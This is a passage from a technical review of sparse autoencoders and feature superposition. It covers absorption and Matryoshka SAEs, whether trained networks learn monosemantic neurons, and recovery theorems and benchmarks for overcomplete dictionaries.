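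The two descriptions make different predictions about new inputs. If f₂ occurs alone for the first time, the true dictionary represents it exactly. The absorbing dictionary would need √2g − f₁, which a ReLU SAE cannot produce because its activations cannot be negative. Its best reconstruction has a squared error of 0.5, half the squared length of the input. The true dictionary is therefore preferable if the features could in principle vary separately, even if they did not do so in the training data. "Dog" may never occur without "animal", but colour and shape can vary separately, so a dictionary learned from red triangles should also be able to represent the red in a red square.

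The sparsest description of a network's activations may also differ from the one the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistics, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. In its example, a network represents red and blue squares and circles. An SAE with one latent for each of the four combinations needs only one active latent per input, while an SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes needs two. An SAE will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

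Sparsity can also favour describing colours and shapes separately. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, this takes six active latents, whereas describing every pairing takes nine. But the network might still use the pairings, so the sparser description is not reliable evidence about the network's computation in either case.

Intervening on the word "short" showed that the model needed the S component of the "short" latent to name the letter, so it was using the general S direction on that word. The "starts with S" latent should therefore have been active, even if leaving it inactive made the description sparser. Someone who used that latent as a detector would miss the word without any warning.

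Leask and colleagues doubt that any single SAE width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. This advice is reasonable for tasks with a measurable outcome, but it offers little help to someone who wants to know which features a network has.

### Penalties and tied weights

Till proposed penalising the cosine similarity between decoder directions, since a composed feature overlaps with its parts. In a quick trial reported in the comments, such a penalty reduced an SAE's reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0, but this does not show that the latents are better. Anders and colleagues tried the penalty on their two-dimensional data, where it failed. The four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four original directions, so both sets receive the same penalty. With one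 version of the penalty, some latents also collapsed onto each other.

Another remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent reads from the same direction it writes to. Absorption requires the parent's latent to write f₁ but stay inactive on f₁ + f₂. A tied latent along f₁ cannot do this, because its inner product with both f₁ and f₁ + f₂ is 1. In *Broken Latents*, tied SAEs with spare latents recovered perpendicular features perfectly, even in a hierarchy, and the extra latents died. With fewer latents than features, however, tied SAEs mixed parents and children. Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B also showed similar problems.

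Tied weights should prevent absorption of common children, but the calculation for the turned basis suggests that a tied SAE may learn that basis instead of the true one. A tied SAE with two latents can use g and h to represent both inputs exactly, without negative activations, and this has a lower ℓ1 penalty than the true basis when b/a is above 0.71.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction term instead. Like the Russian dolls it is named after, a Matryoshka SAE contains smaller SAEs. Its designers choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and add up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on:

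L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + other terms,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The early latents have to do a reasonable job without the later ones, which should make them represent general features.

The animal example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first latent writes f₁ and the loss includes both one-latent and two-latent reconstructions. If the first latent fires on both inputs, the one-latent reconstruction misses only f₂ when both features are present, which adds b to the average error. If it does not fire when f₂ is present, the reconstruction misses f₁ + f₂, which adds 2b. Absorption therefore increases the error by b but reduces the ℓ1 penalty by only 0.59λb, so it lowers the total loss only if λ exceeds about 1.7.

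Nesting can also discourage composed features. With three colours and three shapes, the first six latents can hold all the separate features but not all nine combinations. This works only if one of the chosen sizes is large enough for the separate features but too small for all the combinations. With two colours and two shapes, both descriptions use four latents, so a size of four gives no reason to prefer the separate features.

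Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on a tree of on/off features in 20 dimensions, where each child feature could occur only with its parent. A standard SAE with the correct number of latents showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size kept the parents' latents active when their children were present, and its directions matched the true features apart from slight mixing. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs showed much less absorption than standard ones and were better at removing a chosen concept from the model's activations. They also did better at sparse probing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, an earlier paper on the design, reported mixed results on sparse probing and automated interpretability.

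However, they take somewhat longer to train, and they reconstruct activations slightly less well. The earlier account found that the language model's loss was nevertheless similar when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Sparsity and reconstruction can favour false features, so slightly less accurate reconstruction is weak evidence against the design.

Hedging is a more serious problem, because the smallest SAE inside a Matryoshka SAE is deliberately too narrow. In the earlier calculation with (a, b) = (0.3, 0.1), the best single latent was tilted 17° towards the child. Training on the two-latent reconstruction as well should leave a smaller tilt, because two latents with non-negative activations cannot represent both f₁ and f₁ + f₂ exactly if one latent points between them. The remaining tilt may explain the slight mixing in the toy experiment. According to a comment on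 *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the mixing remained even when the loss included every possible size.

The order in which the latents learn features is another weak point. In an example from the same discussion, a parent with strength 2 is present in 30% of samples, and a child with strength 10 is present in 15%. Their average squared contributions are 1.2 and 15, so the first latent would probably learn the child and merge the parent into it.

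In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They found that adjusting the weight of each reconstruction error in the loss gave a better balance between the two but eliminated neither.

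## Whether trained networks find the features themselves

Researchers train SAEs to find features. Networks that classify images or predict text have a different objective, but their neurons could still come to match the hidden features of their inputs. Researchers could then read the features from the neurons without a separate dictionary.

### Tuned neurons and layers that contain features

A neuron in the first hidden layer, with weights w, receives the signal w · x from an input x = Fs. The neuron is tuned to feature i if w is a multiple of fᵢ, because its activation then depends on sᵢ alone. A layer contains feature i if some weighted sum of its activations gives sᵢ.

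Containing a feature is a much weaker property than having a neuron tuned to it. The input x already contains every orthonormal feature, however mixed, since fᵢ · x = sᵢ. A linear layer with random weights and at least d neurons almost always contains them too. So if a linear classifier can read a feature from a layer, that is no evidence that any neuron is tuned to the feature or that training put it there.

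### The rotation symmetry of gradient descent

If every neuron in the first layer receives every input coordinate, gradient descent treats mixed and unmixed features alike. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. The inputs affect the network only through the inner products w · x. Applying a rotation R to both the inputs and the weights leaves these products unchanged, because (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x. The gradient for w is x times a number that depends on x only through the inner products, so every gradient step rotates with the data. If the initial weights have a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians of equal variance, the rotated starting point is as likely as the original.

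When there are as many features as dimensions, we can compare a network trained on s with one trained on x = Fs. A neuron in the second network is exactly as likely to become tuned to f₁ as a neuron in the first is to become tuned to the first coordinate, so mixing the inputs makes the features no harder to find. The ℓ1 search described earlier is also unaffected by this mixing, and it finds the features because the statistics of the coefficients distinguish them from other directions. A network likewise needs something in its inputs or labels that distinguishes the features, and a non-linearity that makes training sensitive to it.

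The axes of a hidden layer of linear neurons are as arbitrary as those of word embeddings, so gradient descent does not favour neurons tuned to single features over neurons that mix them. Something else has to make the neuron axes special, such as a non-linearity that acts on each neuron separately, an optimiser that rescales each weight separately, or dropout.

### What the symmetry costs

The symmetry makes learning inefficient when the label depends on a single input coordinate. *How Rotation Invariant Algorithms Are Fooled by Noise on Sparse Targets* (2025), the published version of the work by Warmuth and colleagues, shows that this remains true with more samples than dimensions if the labels are noisy. For p samples and label noise of variance σ², the expected error of any rotation-invariant algorithm is at least

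((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + p/d).

An algorithm that changes large weights faster than small ones needs far less data, with an error of order σ² log d/p. For d = 1,024, σ = 1 and 200 samples per dimension, the lower bound is 0.0050, while this algorithm has a proven error of at most 0.0007 with 99.9% probability. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves for logistic regression that this gap can occur even with noise-free probabilities if the learner sees only labels drawn from them.

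The faster algorithm would lose this advantage if mixing spread the relevant feature over all coordinates. The lower bound also assumes that the input distribution is rotationally symmetric, as it is with Gaussian coefficients, which hide the features completely. Sparse coefficients break that symmetry, so the bound does not rule out efficient learning in the standard hidden-feature model.

Real images are not rotationally symmetric either, but ordinary networks may fail to take advantage of this. Warmuth and colleagues trained two versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. One had an ordinary first layer. In the other, each first-layer weight was a product of two parameters, which breaks the symmetry. Both reached 85% accuracy. When they added as many random noise pixels as real ones, the second network still reached 85%, but the ordinary one fell to 71%.

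### Contrastive learning with an orthonormal dictionary

The theory closest to the hidden-feature model is that of Wen and Li, whose data combine orthonormal features, {−1, 0, 1} coefficients and dense noise:

x = Fs + ξ,

where d is a large power of n and θ is of order log log n/n. The noise ξ is Gaussian with variance of order √(log n)/n in every direction. Each feature is spread over many coordinates, with no entry much larger than 1/√d.

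The network has one layer of about n^1.01 neurons. Each neuron computes

h(x) = ReLU(w · x − b) − ReLU(−w · x − b),

which is zero when w · x lies between −b and b. In contrastive learning, the network learns without labels to produce similar outputs for two views of the same sample and dissimilar outputs for different samples. Wen and Li create the two views by data augmentation. They randomly split the coordinates into two halves, and each view keeps one half, doubled in size, and sets the other to zero.

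They prove that gradient descent then gives each neuron large components along at most a constant number of features. Its components along all other features and along the noise directions are small, even when added together. For every feature, at least one neuron has a large component only along that feature, so its weight vector points almost exactly along it. Other neurons may still combine several features, so even this favourable theorem allows polysemantic neurons.

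Without augmentation, the two views are identical and the network learns the noise. Its output for x points in almost the same direction as its output for ξ alone. The contrastive loss is still close to zero because the noise makes samples easy to tell apart. The noise vector is much longer than the signal and nearly perpendicular from one sample to the next. Features distinguish samples less well because different samples share them.

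Augmentation removes this shortcut by masking a different half of the coordinates in each view. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it no longer makes the views similar. A feature spread over many coordinates survives in both halves, and its inner product with either view is still close to its coefficient. A feature that lay along a single coordinate would appear in only one view. This method therefore relies on mixing, whereas mixing makes no difference to gradient descent without the masks.

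The thresholds explain how neurons come to respond mainly to individual features. At first b = 0, so h(x) = w · x and the layer is linear. The weights grow at the same rate along every feature, which separates the features' span from the noise but leaves the features mixed, much as PCA would. Wen and Li then raise b to about √(2 log n/n) times the length of w. This is roughly the largest component that a random vector of that length in the span has along any of the n features. A single active feature can then trigger a neuron only if w already has an unusually large component along it. Wen and Li set the thresholds by hand to simplify the proof, though they say that training also raises them on synthetic data.

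The trained layer also makes the features easier to use. Suppose a later task depends on a weighted sum of all the coefficients, with weights of similar size. A linear read-out of x picks up a little noise from each of the n feature directions, and the total noise exceeds the signal. The trained neurons remove most of this noise before a read-out sums their outputs, so about n^1.001 labelled samples are enough to learn the task.

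### Adversarial training and impure neurons

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study a similar model with labels. F is square and orthonormal, and about k features are active in each sample, with k below √d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all the coefficients. They train a two-layer network with slightly more than d neurons.

Chance differences in the initial weights determine which feature each neuron learns. A few neurons start with a slightly larger component along one feature than along any other, and this component grows faster than the rest. For every feature, at least one neuron starts with such an advantage. But after ordinary training, the weights of these neurons are not pure. Up to constants, they are

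w ≈ fⱼ + (k/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cᵢfᵢ,

where cᵢ is the weight of feature i in the label. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a dense mixture. It arises because moving any neuron slightly towards Σcᵢfᵢ improves its correlation with the label, and gradient descent adds up these small improvements. The mixture appears even if training starts from the pure features. Allen-Zhu and Li chose an orthonormal dictionary partly to show that overlap between features is not the cause.

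With 10,000 features, 28 of them active, and all the constants set to 1, the mixture has length 0.28. This puts the neuron's weights 16° from the feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. The mixture adds only about 0.003 to the neuron's response to an ordinary sample, because few of its components are active. But a perturbation of length 1 along the mixture changes the response by 0.28. An attacker can combine such changes across neurons to reverse the network's answer with a small perturbation, a weakness that a recovery score of 0.96 would not reveal.

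Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs of this kind to the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that it makes the network robust while changing the weights only slightly, which they call feature purification. They do not prove that the neurons come to equal the features, since resisting a weak attack may not require removing the whole mixture. This account requires features to be sparse. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) notes that if every feature were always active, purifying the neurons would not reduce the adversarial loss.

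### Neurons that specialise in clusters

Labels can also identify directions that the inputs alone would not. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data from several clusters. Each cluster has its own mean and its own predictive direction, along which the input determines the label. In the first experiment, with 25 clusters, the inputs have the same Gaussian distribution along every predictive direction in every cluster, so only the labels distinguish these directions.

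Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its weights lie within about 26° of the plane spanned by one cluster's mean and predictive direction. They call a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation comes from that cluster. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two weighted sums of the input, one of which acts as a gate.

| Non-linearity | Specialised, 25 clusters | Of these, monosemantic | Specialised, 50 clusters | Of these, monosemantic |
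|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 65.7% | 22.2% | 99.5% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 45.7% | 74.6% | 65.4% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 95.6% | 75.3% | 99.2% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 71.8% | 39.9% | 68.9% |

The percentages of specialised neurons are based only on active neurons, and the ReLU network had far more of these than the GELU network. With 25 clusters, it had about 600 specialised neurons, compared with about 340 for GELU. The means and predictive directions lay along the input axes in that experiment but not in the one with 50 clusters, where many neurons still specialised.

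A specialised neuron may fire on other clusters because inputs from those clusters also vary along its predictive direction. A gate that opens only near the right cluster mean can prevent this, which may explain ReGLU's high scores. Even a neuron that fires on only one cluster can still mix features. In a simplified case with very small initial weights, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that every neuron moves towards a single cluster's plane early in training. The direction it approaches has components along both the mean and the predictive direction, so the neuron mixes them if they are separate features.

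### Non-negative activations and energy costs

Limiting neural activity can favour neurons tuned to single features, even without labels. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) measures activity as energy, the average sum of squared activations. Rotating the activations does not change this sum. But if activations cannot be negative, each neuron needs an offset large enough to keep it at or above zero, and mixing features increases that offset, which raises the energy.

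In the earlier two-neuron example, the first neuron's activation is 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂. If the coefficients s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the activation can fall to −1.4, so the neuron needs an offset of 1.4. A neuron tuned to one feature needs an offset of 1. The total energy of the two neurons is 4.6 when they mix the features and 2.7 when each is tuned to one.

Whittington and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a dictionary that is orthonormal up to scale. They assume independent coefficients with equal variance and a range symmetric around zero. Among linear, non-negative representations that reproduce x exactly and have read-out weights of a fixed total size, each neuron in the lowest-energy ones depends on at most one feature. In experiments on an orthogonal mixture of six uniform variables, removing any one of the constraints led to mixed neurons.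 Penalties that encouraged sparsity did not produce neurons tuned to single features. This is unsurprising for uniform coefficients, since the ℓ1 penalty was lower for the diagonals than for the true axes in the earlier colour-and-shape example.

Independence is sufficient for features to get separate neurons, but not necessary. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derive an exact condition that depends mainly on which extreme values occur together. Correlated features can still have separate neurons if every combination of their extremes occurs. "Animal" (s₁) and "dog" (s₂) fail this condition because a dog never occurs without an animal. Since s₁ − s₂ is never negative, a neuron that fires only for animals other than dogs needs no offset, and the best representation includes mixed neurons. After absorption,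 an SAE's parent latent also fires only for animals other than dogs.

Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in non-linear networks. They trained one to report which region of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Removing extreme combinations of the two variables from the data made neurons mix them, while removing combinations along the diagonal did not. These networks had explicit penalties on activity and weights, and the one in this experiment did not separate the two variables without all the constraints. Ordinary networks often have ReLUs and weight decay but no penalty on activity.

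### Non-linearities, optimisers and dropout

Activations can also line up with the neuron axes because of the network's non-linearity rather than any hidden feature. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared autoencoders with two versions of the tanh function. The usual version acts on each neuron separately, while the other rescales the whole activation vector without changing its direction. Only the usual version produced clusters of activations organised around the axes, even though the underlying data were close to continuous. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), a network applied tanh along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 neurons, and its activations gathered around those directions instead of the neuron axes.

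The optimiser has a similar effect. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that this breaks rotation symmetry and leaves only signed permutations as symmetries. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head. Plain gradient descent kept each pair equivalent, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%.

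Adam's sensitivity to the axes does not mean that it finds features that lie along them. If the gradients for two weights are 1 and 0.1, gradient descent changes the first weight ten times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes both equally. Warmuth and colleagues found that Adam and the related optimiser Adagrad move away from targets that depend on one coordinate, and learn the noise before the signal. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) showed that even a small rotation of the data can make Adam perform worse than gradient descent where it had performed better.

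Adam also seems to cause outlier channels, which are individual neurons with extremely large activations. According to earlier work that *S2D* (2026) summarises, these are much weaker in models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Rotating the basis in which Adam operates removes them without harming performance.

Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, can push features towards the neuron axes or away from them. An informal experiment tested this in the ReLU output model, a toy network that compresses sparse features s into a smaller hidden layer h = Ws and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Without dropout, rotating the hidden space doesn't change the output, and across many runs with two hidden neurons the learned features pointed in every direction equally often. Low dropout rates made the features avoid the neuron axes, while rates above about 50%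 made them line up with the axes. The effect was weak or absent when the features were dense.

A calculation suggests why the direction could change. If dropout removes each neuron with probability r, the reading of a unit feature f with coefficient 1 has variance r(1 − r)Σfₖ⁴, where fₖ is the feature's component on neuron k. This variance is lowest when the feature is spread evenly over the neurons, which favours mixing. But dropout also creates interference between mixed features. If f₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and f₂ = (1, −1)/√2, an input containing only f₁ gives a reading of ½ for f₂ when the second neuron is removed. Features along the axes don't interfere, and at high dropout rates this may outweigh the lower variance of mixed features.

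## When there are more features than dimensions

When features outnumber dimensions, some of them must overlap. The overlap causes interference, so reading the coefficients is a separate problem, even for an observer who knows the dictionary.

### Three features in a plane

Suppose the observer already knows all three unit vectors from the earlier example, which lie in a plane 120° apart. The table gives their inner products with each of four inputs, before and after applying a ReLU.

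| Coefficients s | f₁ · x | f₂ · x | f₃ · x | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0) |

With one active feature, the false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them. With two, the ReLU keeps the right features but outputs each at half its strength. Doubling all the readings would correct the second input but make the first one wrong. A decoder could get both inputs right by first identifying which two features are present and then solving two equations in two unknowns, but this takes more than one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

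No decoder can recover the last two inputs with certainty. The three features add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every coefficient leaves x unchanged. The coefficients (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) therefore give the same activation vector, and an observer who prefers sparse descriptions will choose the second. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the first as an example of "feature vanishing", because two of its three features disappear from the read-out.

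The problem is worse when coefficients can be negative. Since f₁ + f₂ = −f₃, an input made by adding f₁ and f₂ is identical to one made from f₃ alone with a coefficient of −1. The sparsest description uses only f₃, which is wrong if the input was made from f₁ and f₂.

### How much overlap a read-out can tolerate

Let M be the largest absolute inner product between two different features, and suppose that k features are active, each with coefficient 1 or −1. Each active feature adds at most M of interference to any other feature's reading. In absolute value, the reading of an active feature is therefore at least 1 − (k − 1)M, and that of an absent feature is at most kM. A threshold can always separate the two if

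k < ½(1 + 1/M).

For orthonormal features, M = 0, so there is no limit on k. For the three features in the plane, M = ½, which allows only one active feature. If M = 0.15, the limit is three.

In this worst case, all the interference has the same sign. If the features point in random directions, most of it cancels, and the interference from k active features is typically about √(k/d). With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, that is 0.21, small enough for a threshold to correctly determine whether most features are active. But with thousands of features in the dictionary, at least one is more likely to have a large false reading by chance, so k has to be smaller than d by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

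### How sparsity produces overlapping features

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce overlapping features. They used the ReLU output model, which computes h = Ws and reconstructs s as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature has its own axis in the input s, and the columns of W are the features' directions in the hidden layer.

The simplest case has two equally important on/off features and one hidden neuron. The network could store the first feature and always output θ for the second, which gives an average squared error of θ(1 − θ). Or it could store the features in opposite directions, so that h = s₁ − s₂. The ReLUs then recover both features unless they occur together and cancel, so the average squared error is 2θ². At θ = 0.1, the errors are 0.09 and 0.02, and sharing the neuron is better whenever θ is below 1/3.

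Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of decreasing importance into two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With 80% of the coefficients equal to zero, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon have an inner product of 0.31, so some of the interference is positive, and the network needs a negative offset b as well as the ReLU to remove it.

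Sparsity did not cause overlap when there were enough dimensions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the same kind of network with 20 equally important features and 20 hidden neurons. Every feature had its own dimension at all seven sparsity levels, from no zeros to 99% zeros. A first run showed 82% of the features in superposition at the sparsest level only because the network had not finished training. Rare features provide few gradient updates, and increasing the number of steps from 1,500 to 8,000 removed the overlap.

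In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied much larger versions with up to 10,000 features, all equally important. In one set of networks, all features were also equally common, and about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks nevertheless split the features into two groups, one with vectors of similar length and one with vectors close to zero. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored every feature. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

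The critical width grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is now the average number of active features. Leaving a feature out causes an error that does not depend on the width, while storing it adds interference that falls as the width grows. The transition occurs roughly where this error and the interference are equal. If some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first and needs a greater width to store them all.

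Guo and colleagues point out that the same formula in compressed sensing gives the number of random measurements needed to recover a list with k non-zero entries when the dictionary is known. So in this toy model, a network begins to store all the features at about the width where someone who knew their directions could decode them. An observer who has only the activations must still find those directions.

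### Why searches for single directions fail

The earlier methods search for a direction u along which the data are unusually sparse or have an unusual fourth moment. When the features overlap, that direction may not be a feature.

If the three features in the plane have independent coefficients, each non-zero with probability θ = 0.1, a projection onto f₁ is non-zero in 27% of samples, because f₂ and f₃ also contribute to it. A projection onto the direction perpendicular to f₁ contains only f₂ and f₃, and is non-zero in 19%. The sparsest projections are therefore perpendicular to features. The ℓ1 objective has the same problem. When the coefficients are very sparse, it is proportional to the sum of |fᵢ · u|, which is 2 along a feature and 1.73 perpendicular to one.

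When three features lie 120° apart in a plane, the fourth moment can give no information about their directions. If the coefficients are symmetric and have equal variances, it depends on the direction of u only through Σ(fᵢ · u)⁴, which is 9/8 for every unit vector u. The sixth moment does vary with u, so the features can still be recovered in principle. Non-negative coefficients also help, because the third moment is then highest along the features.

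### Recovery theorems for overlapping features

Methods for overcomplete dictionaries usually estimate all the features together. Arora and colleagues analyse one that alternates between two steps. It uses the current dictionary to estimate sparse coefficients, then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. In addition to conditions on the coefficients, their guarantee has three main requirements:

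- No two features have an inner product above μ/√d, where a small μ means low overlap.
- At most k features are active in a sample, with k below a small constant times √d/(μ log d).
- The number of features is at most a constant multiple of d, and they are spread out fairly evenly rather than concentrated near a few directions.

The limit on k is the worst-case condition derived above, with M = μ/√d and a logarithm that makes it stricter. Theorems for orthonormal dictionaries, by contrast, allow a constant fraction of the features to be active.

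If every estimated feature starts within a distance of order 1/log d of a true one, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step until it reaches about √(k/d). A modified update that removes the contribution of the feature being adjusted from the others reduces the error almost to zero. Arora and colleagues also give a procedure for finding a good enough start. It needs nk samples, up to logarithmic factors, and does not require the number of features in advance.

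These results describe how the limits grow with d, but they guarantee little at practical sizes. Among 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.17, which makes μ about 4.8. The bound on k is then below 1 even before multiplying by the small constant. Algorithms may still handle far more active features than the guarantee covers, but Arora and colleagues note that alternating methods do not seem to work much beyond √d active features even in practice.

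### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Cui and colleagues ask whether the best SAE has the true features as its latents. They consider an SAE with tied weights, no offsets and no sparsity penalty, trained on features with independent non-negative coefficients. Their first theorem is that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error if overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons. With that dictionary, the SAE estimates the coefficients as ReLU(Fᵀx), which produces the errors in the table above. Two further theorems cover features so rare that practically no two occur together. The true features are then an optimal solution, and the only one if the SAE has one latent per feature. A single active feature causes no false readings after the ReLU if no two features have a positive inner product.

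That last condition excludes the case that matters most for language models, in which features greatly outnumber dimensions. A d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d directions whose pairwise inner products are all zero or negative.

The theorems are also too strong for a ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty. Such an SAE can have two latents along each of any d perpendicular axes, one in each direction. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, these 2d latents reconstruct every input exactly, whatever the features are. In the plane, four latents along the neuron axes give zero error, while latents along the three true features leave an error whenever two of the features occur together. If the features are d opposite pairs along perpendicular axes, the same pairs rotated by any angle also give zero error, so the solution is not unique. Only a limit on the number of active latents, or a penalty on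 their activations, can give the true features an advantage.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) start from non-uniqueness in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They let the encoder and decoder differ, and replace the full loss with a sum of the errors on inputs that contain a single feature. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE correctly reconstructs each feature when it appears alone. With more latents than features, many SAEs satisfy this condition, including some whose latents match no feature.

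The approximation requires θ ≤ 1/n, and its error is at most n²θ²C, where C is the SAE's largest squared error on any input. At θ = 1/n, this bound equals C, so it is uninformative. The theory is useful only when θ is much smaller than 1/n, so that nearly every non-empty sample contains just one feature.

Tang and colleagues also show how training can get stuck even when features don't overlap. In their example, two perpendicular features share one latent that points halfway between them, and the second latent never fires. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error as long as the same latents fire on the same features. Rotating the shared latent in the encoder and decoder at once doesn't help either, because any improvement on one feature is offset by a loss on the other. To reduce the error, training has to revive the dead latent. Consistent with this, restarting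 dead latents lowered the final loss of an SAE they trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

### Tests with slightly more features than dimensions

Tests since Conjecture's 2022 report show that success depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, arranged to overlap as little as possible. About 10 features were active in each sample, which is well outside the range of their approximation. The SAEs had 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

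| SAE design | Features recovered | Average best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 |

With 16,000 random directions, the average best cosine would be about 0.15, so the first two designs did little better than chance. The choice of penalty may partly explain the poor results. In a smaller test by Bal, which used a looser standard for recovery, an SAE recovered 15% of the features with an ℓ1 penalty of 0.003 and 77% with a penalty of 0.1.

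Tang and colleagues propose "feature anchoring", which adds a penalty that pulls some latents towards true features, which must be known in advance. It modestly raised recovery of the remaining features, from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK.

### When the dictionary is right but the coefficients are wrong

Nelson and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reading the coefficients can be the bottleneck. They trained SAEs with signed latents on synthetic data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions. SAEs from separate training runs learned similar directions, but when two of them processed the same input, only 49% of the latents active in either were active in both.

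They then kept the learned directions and replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time and refits the coefficients after each choice. The overlap rose to 91%, and an SAE trained with a five-step encoder reached 99.7%. This gap would not arise with an orthonormal dictionary.

The regulariser that Nelson and colleagues added to the iSAE discourages overlap between latents likely to be active together. For a set S of latents with unit decoder directions wᵢ, it equals

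R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

For each input, S contains the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs in absolute value, where k is the number of latents allowed to fire. R is zero if the directions in S are perpendicular, and 0.25 for any two of the three features in the plane. Latents that never appear in S together can overlap without penalty, so the regulariser encourages directions to be close to orthonormal only within each small group.

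They prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same directions and coefficients, up to order and sign, if both reconstruct the data well, have little overlap of this kind and use their latents in sufficiently varied combinations. This doesn't guarantee that the SAEs have found the true features, because both could learn exactly the same dictionary in which specific latents have absorbed general ones.

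The regulariser had almost no effect on data with random features, which overlap little anyway. When the true features came in clusters of similar directions, it raised the agreement between dictionaries from 0.804 to 0.843. On the language model Pythia-160M, it reduced R from 0.183 to 0.114. The active latents became less consistent with the SAEs' own one-layer encoders, where their overlap fell from 63% to 53%, but more consistent with matching pursuit as the encoder, where it rose from 40% to 47%. The regulariser had therefore made the learned dictionary easier to decode, but the one-layer encoders did not benefit.

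### A benchmark with 21 features per dimension

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is much closer in scale to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies. On average, a feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

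Five SAE designs with 4,096 latents were trained on 200 million samples each, and each latent was tested as a detector for the feature it matched best. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no false alarms or missed detections. Raising the L0 reduced missed detections but caused more false alarms.

Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a simple read-out can recover most of the information despite interference. A rough calculation also suggests that interference is weak relative to the features. The activation vectors have a length of about 28, so their component along a random direction in 768 dimensions is about 1, while an active feature typically has a strength between 4 and 5. The SAEs' main difficulty must therefore be finding the right directions without labels.

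Superposition is only one possible cause of the errors, because the benchmark combines it with narrow SAEs, correlations and hierarchies, which cause errors even when the features are perpendicular.

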